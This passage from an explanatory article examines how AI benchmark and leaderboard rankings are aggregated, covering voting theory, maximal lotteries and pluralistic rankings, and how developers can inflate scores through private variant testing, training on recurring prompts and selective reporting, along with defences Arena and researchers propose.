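The impossibility returns if the tester does not fix that exchange rate. Suppose the order of A and B may depend only on their own scores, and the ranking must stay the same when any test's scores are multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. If A leads B by 80 to 60 on a test, such a change can turn these scores into 51 and 50, or into any other pair with A ahead. The ranking can then depend only on who leads on each test, not on the size of the lead, so Arrow's theorem applies again. The geometric mean avoids this because its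 ranking is unaffected by multiplication but can change under shifts, so the ratio between two positive scores still matters.

Even when tests share a common scale, Zhang and Hardt note that a point may be easier to gain on one test than on another, in which case the mean rewards progress on the easier test more.

### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

Arrow's theorem shows that a conflict exists but not how much it matters in practice. Zhang and Hardt measured this on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. They define diversity as the disagreement between the tests' rankings. For n tests and m models, where Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks and R̄ is the average of these sums,

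diversity = 1 − 12 × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (n² (m³ − m))

This is 0 if all tests agree, and 0.96 for the nine tests above before D joins.

For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt calculated the effect of replacing some of a test's correct answers with random labels. If a share α of the original labels is kept, each model's score becomes α × (old score) + (1 − α) × (chance score). The last term is the same for all models, so the noise affects the ranking in the same way as multiplying the test's weight by α. They then searched for the combination of α values across tests, down to 1% or less, that changed the ranking most.

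| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that swap | Largest move, as a share of the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across all the benchmarks that average scores, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of swapped pairs and at 0.77 with the largest move. The trend lines also include artificial benchmarks with identical tests or random scores, so the relationship may be weaker among real benchmarks alone.

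Part of this trade-off is arithmetic, because if A is ahead on one test and B on another, weights can be chosen to put either one first. An α of 1% is also an extreme change. The results of a milder search are more worrying. It kept at least half of each test's labels, so the relative weights of any two tests changed by at most a factor of two. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 13% of pairs still swapped order, and one of the 100 models moved about 45 places.

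For the benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models, then added whichever weaker models disturbed that ranking most. The correlations with diversity were lower, at 0.61 and 0.50. On more than half of the eleven benchmarks, one model moved by at least half the length of the list. But seven of the benchmarks come from HEIM, a suite that tests 26 image generators, so the top fifth is about five models and half the list is two places.

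### Rankings with enough structure

Arrow's demand that a rule work for any results may be stronger than a tester needs, because real results follow patterns. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studies three patterns under which a simple majority meets all the other demands. Here the voters are metrics, such as accuracy and speed, and they vote separately on each subject in a benchmark.

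The best-known pattern is single-peakedness. The models can be arranged on a line, for instance from small to large, so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of metrics, the median of these top-ranked models beats every other model on a majority of metrics. For any model to the right of the median, more than half of the metrics have their top-ranked model at the median or further left, so they rank the median model higher. The same argument applies to models on the left. After the winner is removed, the remaining rankings are still single-peaked, so the same method gives second place, and so on.

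The exam subject Human Aging has this pattern for three models:

| Metric | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Newer GPT-4, older GPT-4, GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | GPT-3.5, older GPT-4, newer GPT-4 |
| Short output | Older GPT-4, GPT-3.5, newer GPT-4 |

The older GPT-4 is in the middle of the line and beats each of the other models on two of the three metrics. In Formal Logic, by contrast, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4.

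In the second pattern, group separability, any set of three or more models splits into two groups so that every metric ranks one group entirely above the other, though metrics may differ on which group ranks higher. This pattern also requires an odd number of metrics. In the third, near-consensus, any two metrics differ on the order of at most one pair of models.

Gordienko and colleagues looked for these patterns in HELM MMLU, which records several metrics for 23 models on MMLU's 57 subjects. They combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of three to six metrics. The table shows how often a pattern held on all 57 subjects.

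| Pattern | All 3,486 combinations | Accuracy metrics only | With speed or length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-peaked | 40.9% | 99.0% | 33.1% |
| Group-separable | 34.7% | 88.0% | 27.5% |
| Near-consensus | 13.2% | 79.3% | 4.3% |

At least one pattern held throughout in 46.5% of combinations. But the four accuracy metrics are nearly the same, differing only in how strictly they compare a model's answer with the correct text. The patterns are therefore most common where there is little disagreement, which fits the trade-off Zhang and Hardt found. The patterns also became rarer as the sets of models grew, and most sets had only three to five models.

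The patterns guarantee a coherent ranking, but one can also occur without them. Even with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the majority produced a coherent ranking in 81% of single-subject cases. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning data sets, only 4 of 80 data sets had one of the patterns, but 40 gave a coherent ranking. On another 21, one model beat all the others. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues suggest a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. This ruled out some models on 18 of the 19.

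These guarantees apply to each subject separately. The theorems don't cover combining the 57 subject rankings into one, which is another vote with the subjects as voters.

### When two halves of a suite agree

If a rule puts A first on both halves of a test suite, it would be strange for it to put B first on the whole suite. A rule that could do this would also let the tester influence the winner by choosing how to divide the tests. In the 1970s, the voting theorist Peyton Young formalized this idea as a requirement that if two separate groups of voters agree on a winner, the combined group should choose it too.

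The mean score meets this requirement. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) states that, among rules that use only rankings, the requirement leads to point scoring. Each place earns a fixed number of points, and the rule adds them up. The mean win rate is equivalent to such a rule, with one point for each model beaten.

Point scoring also makes it easier to shorten a suite. In *Metritocracy*, Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025) require the short suite to preserve, within an error ε, the share of tests that put each model in the top r, for every r. A model's average points are a weighted sum of these shares, so they change by at most ε times the difference between the points for first and last place. For m models, the number of tests required grows with ln(m)/ε², however large the full suite is.

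But under point scoring, adding a copy of a model can change how the original ranks against other models. If a model gets one point for each model it beats, a copy can help its original, as D lifted B above A in the example with nine tests. If only first places count, a copy can hurt its original instead. A model that comes first on five of nine tests loses to a rival that comes first on the other four if a copy takes two of its first places.

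### Lotteries over models

Brandl and colleagues prove that no reasonably decisive rule for naming a winner or a set of tied winners can both respect agreement between halves and ignore copied models. The theorem requires decisiveness because a rule that always declared all models tied would meet both requirements. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026), "decisive" means that adding one suitable voter must be enough to break any tie.

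The conflict disappears if the result can be a lottery, which gives each model a probability. Let M(x, y) be the number of tests on which x beats y minus the number on which y beats x. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p such that

Σ pₓ × M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every model y, summing over x

No model beats the lottery on average. If one model beats all the others head to head, it gets a probability of 1. In the example with nine tests, the margins are 3 for A over B, 5 for B over C and 1 for C over A, so the lottery gives A a probability of 5/9, B 1/9 and C 3/9. Against A, for instance, the lottery's average margin is zero, because B contributes −3 × 1/9 and C contributes 1 × 3/9. When D is added, it gets a probability of zero because B beats it on every test, and the other three probabilities stay the same.

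Agreement between halves follows from the definition. The margins on the whole suite are the sums of the margins on the halves, so if no model beats the lottery on either half, none beats it on the whole suite. Brandl and colleagues show that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets both this requirement and a slightly stronger version of the requirement about copies, which also determines how the copies share their probability.

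Maximal lotteries are closely related to Nash averaging between models. Both find the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, but Nash averaging uses log-odds instead of margins. In the example, if the shares of tests won are treated as win rates, Nash averaging would give A, B and C weights of 58%, 10% and 32%, compared with 56%, 11% and 33% under maximal lotteries. The change is small, but Nash averaging lacks the guarantee about halves because the log-odds from two suites can't simply be added when the suites are combined.

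Brandt's *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* also presents maximal lotteries as a way out of Arrow's impossibility, but they still don't make the comparison of two models fully independent of a third. If A beats B and there are no other models, A gets everything. If a third model, C, loses to B but beats A, then A's share depends on how clearly B beats C, and B's share depends on how clearly C beats A. B therefore gets a larger share than A when C beats A by a larger margin than B beats C, even though A beats B.

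A leaderboard can use the lottery's probabilities without picking a model at random. Brandl and colleagues note that the probabilities can also be shares of a budget or of time, so a company might divide its requests between models in these proportions. Lanctot and colleagues get a ranking by repeatedly removing the models with a positive probability and calculating a new lottery for the rest. On AgentBench, which tests language models as agents in eight environments, each of the first six rounds had a single winner, starting with GPT-4, and two models shared the probability in the seventh.

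### Should copied tests count?

Maximal lotteries are unaffected by copied models but not by copied tests, since every test adds to the margins. Lanctot and colleagues prefer this because testers can then give a test more weight by repeating it. When they applied Nash averaging, which sets the weights by rule, to eight agents on 54 Atari games, only four games had any weight. After they added a human and a random player, four games again had weight, but only Breakout was among the original four. On AgentBench, Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task where GPT-4 wasn't first, and GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

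Liu and colleagues reply that open-ended evaluation, where anyone can submit prompts, needs more than protection against copied models. They acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory, and conclude that voting theory is the wrong framework for this kind of evaluation. In their simulation of a growing leaderboard, both the models and the prompts stayed varied under their equilibrium ratings, but not under Elo.

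Neither position works for every kind of test. Suppose two models, A and B, take a test of right-or-wrong questions, and A alone solves 99 of them while B alone solves one. If questions with identical results are treated as copies, the 99 count as one, and any rule that treats the models alike must produce a tie. A tie is absurd if the 99 questions are about different things. Fewer questions would have identical results with more models or finer scores, so discarding apparent copies is safer in a large, detailed table of results than in a small one. Comparing the content of the questions would avoid the problem.

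Who supplies the tests also matters. The builder of a fixed suite can publish the weights. On an open site, nobody has chosen the weights, and a prompt may be common because many people need it or because one visitor keeps submitting it. Counting users instead of prompts would separate these cases.

### Representing groups of users

In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) treat users as the voters and argue that a single ranking can fail a large minority. In their first example, 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. A Bradley–Terry fit follows the majority, so its top three models are the minority's three least favourites. Their second example has the same vote totals for every pair of models, but everyone's favourite is among a, b and c. No rule that uses only pairwise totals, including Bradley–Terry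 and maximal lotteries, can distinguish the two populations.

A ranking fails a proposed requirement called local stability if, for some k, more than 1/k of users prefer the same lower-ranked model to all of the top k models. The Bradley–Terry ranking fails at k = 3 because 40% of users, more than the one-third allowed, prefer f to the top three models, a, b and c. The order a, f, b, c, d, e passes.

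Haghtalab and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by simulating users from Arena data. They took the top 20 models and 20 categories of prompts, and grouped the users around each category's ranking of the models. The Bradley–Terry order violated local stability at the top four and the top five when users stayed close to their group's ranking, but not when users varied widely, because then no large group shared the same complaint. The two new ranking methods they propose satisfied local stability in every case.

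The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. For the method with the stronger proof, it limits the share of dissatisfied users to roughly 64/k, which is above 100% for a list of 20 models. Both methods also need several comparisons from each user and must choose the pairs as they go, so Arena couldn't apply them to votes it has already collected. They assume that each user has one fixed ranking, although the same person may prefer different models for code and for letters.

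Local stability also changes what a rank means. The order a, f, b, c, d, e puts f above b although 60% of users prefer b to f. That makes sense for a list of models to try, but it would mislead a company that wants one model for everybody and takes f for the second-best choice.

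## How developers can exploit the violations

If a score can change while every model stays the same, someone may be able to change it on purpose. The table gives one way to exploit each violated requirement.

| Requirement | What someone could do | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of items | Train a model for the questions that a test repeats most | An experiment shows large gains |
| Splitting | Divide a model's strong subjects more finely than its weak ones | Only possible |
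| Joining | Build a suite's long tasks out of short ones | Only possible |
| Order | Under Elo, stop playing after a winning streak | Only possible |
| Other entrants | Test many versions of a model and publish the best score | Companies have tested many and published few |
| Units | Pick the reference model that makes a lead look largest | Only possible |

Developers could also exploit METR's time horizon, because extra successes on short tasks can lower it. In the earlier example, a developer could add more than three hours to the 50% horizon by making the agent fail 5% of the 10-minute tasks instead of 1%. But the 80% horizon would fall from about 3.2 to 1.8 hours, so anyone who compared the two horizons could notice.

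### Publishing the best of many variants

Developers usually have several candidate versions of a model before a release, and Arena lets them test these under anonymous names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* measured how often they did so in early 2025 by collecting random matches and asking the anonymous models who had made them. It attributed 27 variants to Meta, all tested in March 2025 just before the release of Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Another 16 on the image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. It found no anonymous variants from academic labs.

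Models' answers about who made them are sometimes wrong, so the counts are approximate. The researchers also couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know whether Meta published the highest-scoring variant. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Publishing only the best score rewards copies because every measured score contains some luck. Suppose that N variants are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. The highest measured score then exceeds the true score by this much on average:

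| Variants tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excess, in standard errors | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

After n votes, a model's rating has a standard error of about 347/√n Elo points if its opponents are equally strong and have well-known ratings, and there are no ties. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The best of 27 identical variants would therefore score about 22 points too high after 1,000 votes each.

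Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. If the variants' true scores and the measurement errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points. The highest-scoring of 27 variants then scores about 28 points above the average variant. Half of that lead reflects real quality, and the other half would disappear if Arena tested the chosen variant again.

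The size of the gain is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two figures for the simulated gain, about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary. Arena replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 2.25 × 6.3 ≈ 14 points for that case, so luck alone could plausibly produce Arena's figure. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require a spread of about 27 points, and most of that would have to come from real differences between the variants.

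Arena considers it good to help developers find their best variant, and users do benefit from the better model. But a developer with 27 attempts can still overtake a rival with one. In another simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one this way.

The researchers also tested the effect on the real site. Without telling Arena, they entered the same version of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Arena correctly objected that the confidence intervals of the identical pair overlap, and a 17-point gap is unremarkable when each score has a standard error of about 11. But a developer who can choose which score to publish can use this noise to rank above four more models.

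Developers can gain from entering copies of a model even when they do so publicly. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study developers who care only about their best rank. They assume that Bradley–Terry describes the voters perfectly, so copies don't distort the expected rating gaps between other models. They prove that a developer with a realistic but uncertain chance of first place still gains from entering another copy, provided there are enough models and votes. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%.

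In simulations based on Arena's ratings from January 2026, a single copy moved some models up seven or more places. The gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes per pair of models.

Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models in advance. A model then can't score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks the first above the second. If the first gets 1052 and the second 1069, both count as 1052. The developer's best score is always the first copy's, as if the second had never entered. The method doesn't have to detect copies, but it can harm a developer that ranks its models wrongly. A less strict version ignores the developer's ranking wherever the votes clearly separate two models.

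### More matches and more data

Testing many variants also gives a developer more of the site's prompts. When Cohere had three variants on the site instead of one, the share of prompts it could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A developer also gets more prompts when its models appear in more matches. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all matches, while no model from the start-up Reka took part in more than 3.3%.

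Over the audit period, Google received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. Arena disputed the claim that open models had received only 8.8%, and put their share at 40.9%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* now gives 8.9% for those and 29.7% for models with downloadable weights. The total of 38.6% is close to Arena's figure. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that large developers have more of them.

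These data help developers because some prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much a developer could gain, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on three different mixtures of data and compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts for which a language model judges the responses.

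| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which corresponds to about 200 Elo points against this opponent, while general knowledge didn't improve. Arena replied that Arena-Hard doesn't represent the live site, where people vote on new prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for one trained on this kind of prompt. The experiment is good evidence that such training can raise a score without improving a model more broadly, but it doesn't show how much any company has gained on Arena.

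The site had also nearly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. These included 80% of proprietary models and 88 to 89% of the others. Removal matters when prompts change over time, because a retired model keeps only its old results. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking of the other three.

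### How few votes can decide first place

Luck can decide the top rank because the leading models are often almost tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. The researchers estimated each vote's influence with a fast approximation, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ratings to confirm the change. Their method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the leader.

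| Data | Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, an older GPT-4 version lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets strongly influence a Bradley–Terry fit because it responds to the difference between the actual and predicted results. Without these two votes, the older version overtook a newer one to rank first.

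Two votes were enough to change the order of the two versions of GPT-4 because the models were so close that the data couldn't establish which was better. It would have been more accurate to call them tied. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because it uses expert judges and carefully written questions. It also has only six models, so a large gap between the top two is more likely.

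People outside Arena can't delete votes, but they can add them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found, using an offline copy, that roughly a thousand coordinated votes could alter the leaderboard if the site had no bot protection or other defences. Another study that Huang and colleagues cite found that a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks. Careless voters can also affect the rankings. When researchers replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, two models moved by up to five places.

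Arena's defences include bot detection and a limit on votes from each IP address. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026, it began applying its existing filters more consistently, including one for conversations that reveal a model's identity. In validation, that change moved the rankings only slightly, which suggests that the votes it removed had not been distorting them much.

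### Choosing the model, the settings and the tests

A developer can also gain by choosing what to measure. The best-documented case again involves Llama 4. Meta entered one version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena and released a different one for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the entry's matches, added the downloadable version, and changed its rules.

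Developers have similar freedom in choosing a test's settings. Reiter (2025) writes that Alejandro Cuadron tested OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter attributes the difference to changes OpenAI had made to the test, which might be defensible but ruled out a fair comparison with other systems. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) cites a review in which only 20.7% of 212 papers controlled their settings well enough for a fair comparison.

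A developer can mislead readers by choosing which benchmarks to report, even if every number is correct. Suppose two models are equally good overall, and their scores on each benchmark differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. If each developer reports only the benchmarks on which its model is ahead, each can show an average lead of about 2.4 points.

Index makers have the same freedom. The new tests in version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index widened the leader's margin over the best open-weight model, and many models shifted when Arena redefined its score for command-line use. Both organisations explained their changes, and there is no sign that they meant to favour anyone. But an index maker who already knows the results can see which developers each change would help. Committing to the new weights before running the tests would remove doubt about the maker's motives.

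### What developers improve when every item counts equally

The exploits described so far raise a score without a matching improvement in ability. A benchmark's weights also influence which abilities developers improve. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses this with a principal–agent model from economics, in which one party sets a reward and another decides how to earn it. Here the benchmark's designer sets the weights, and a lab decides where to spend its effort.

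Take a single item with weight v. Suppose that raising its score by y costs the lab y²/(2x), so that a large x means the item is easy to improve. The lab gains v × y from the benchmark, and

v × y − y²/(2x)

is greatest when y = x × v. The lab therefore improves an item more if it has a higher weight or is easier to improve. The item's value to society doesn't enter the lab's decision.

Scores also vary by chance, for instance because two training runs with the same settings give different results. Let s be the variance of this noise and r the lab's aversion to risk. If a point on the item is worth w to society, the total benefit after subtracting the lab's cost and risk is

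w × x × v − x × v²/2 − r × s × v²/2

This is greatest at

v = w × x / (x + r × s)

Here is an example with two items that the lab improves separately:

| | Trivia | Office work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of a point (w) | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of improvement (x) | 4 | 1 |
| Risk from noise (r × s) | 1 | 1 |
| Improvement if both weights are 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Best weight | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Improvement with the best weights | 3.2 | 1.5 |

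With equal weights, the lab improves trivia four times as much as office work, although office work is worth three times as much per point. The best weights raise the total benefit from 3.5 to 3.85. Copying an item also does harm in this model. If the designer enters the trivia item twice, with a weight of 1 each time, the lab gets twice the reward for improving it and raises the trivia score by 8 points instead of 4.

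In practice, one activity can improve many items at once. Haupt and colleagues handle this by replacing the numbers with matrices:

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹ M w

Here v* is the list of best weights and w the list of values. M describes how rewarding one item raises the scores on all of them, and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the noise.

Haupt and colleagues estimated the three ingredients separately for the questions in OLMES, a collection that includes MMLU and HellaSwag. They measured ease of improvement on models with 4 billion parameters. For 50% of the questions, fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest way to improve performance. Reinforcement learning was cheapest for 35%, and more pretraining for 14%. The questions that responded best to pretraining cost about 29 times as much to improve as those that responded best to fine-tuning. They conclude that equal weights encourage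 labs to work on the questions that fine-tuning can improve.

This isn't necessarily a fault, because easy improvements are worth having if people value them. Without noise, the formula gives v = w however easy the item is to improve, and with noise it gives easier items more weight. The loss comes from rewarding items whose value or reliability doesn't justify their weight.

The estimates of value are the weakest part. They come from a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. A language model linked the benchmark questions to kinds of work. By this measure, every mathematics question was worse than at least one general-knowledge question. But the survey leaves out consumers, students and scientists who use AI for research, so it is a poor basis for giving mathematics less weight in general. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge these omissions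 and don't calculate a final set of weights. They measured noise on even smaller models, with 410 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to leading systems.

Another assumption of the model is that a higher score reflects better performance, so better weights wouldn't stop a developer from training on the answers or publishing its luckiest result.

### Blocking an exploit without changing the formula

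Rules about who may enter, and when, can prevent some of these exploits without changing the aggregation rule. The clearest example is counting only votes cast after a model's release. Hays and colleagues note that developers then can't benefit from noise in private tests. A variant that did well in those tests partly through luck has no such advantage in new matches.

Arena has tightened its rules for marking scores that include votes from pre-release testing. At first, it marked a score as "provisional" only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and it removed the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of any model that was anonymous before its release as "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes. The mark is a warning to readers, but the old votes can still affect the score. If a variant's score is 11 points too high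 after 3,000 votes and Arena adds 2,000 fresh ones, the expected excess is still 11 × 3,000/5,000 = 6.6 points.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also requires developers who want a score at launch for a model available early on Arena to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. This addresses the problem with Llama 4 Maverick. Arena doesn't pause or end tests of public models, so a developer can't stop a test when the score is favourable. The April 2026 version of the rules let developers choose a system prompt, a standing instruction that affects how a model answers, but the current version doesn't mention this option.

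Developers can still test several variants, withdraw them and keep the results private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing all scores and limiting developers to perhaps three variants at a time. Even publishing the number of variants would help readers estimate how much of a score might be luck.

Private test sets protect against a different exploit, training on the test questions. Gevers and colleagues also list encryption, licences that forbid such training, and public registers of contaminated benchmarks. Regularly replacing the questions helps too, but they warn that benchmark builders may choose new questions because current models fail them, which can make the test less representative.

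These measures work best against deliberate selection and memorisation. They don't help when a developer releases a smaller model for good reasons and this raises the mean win rate of its larger one. They also don't change how much each subject counts towards the score, so a developer who knows that nearly half of a private test concerns Django can train a model specifically for Django without seeing any of the questions.
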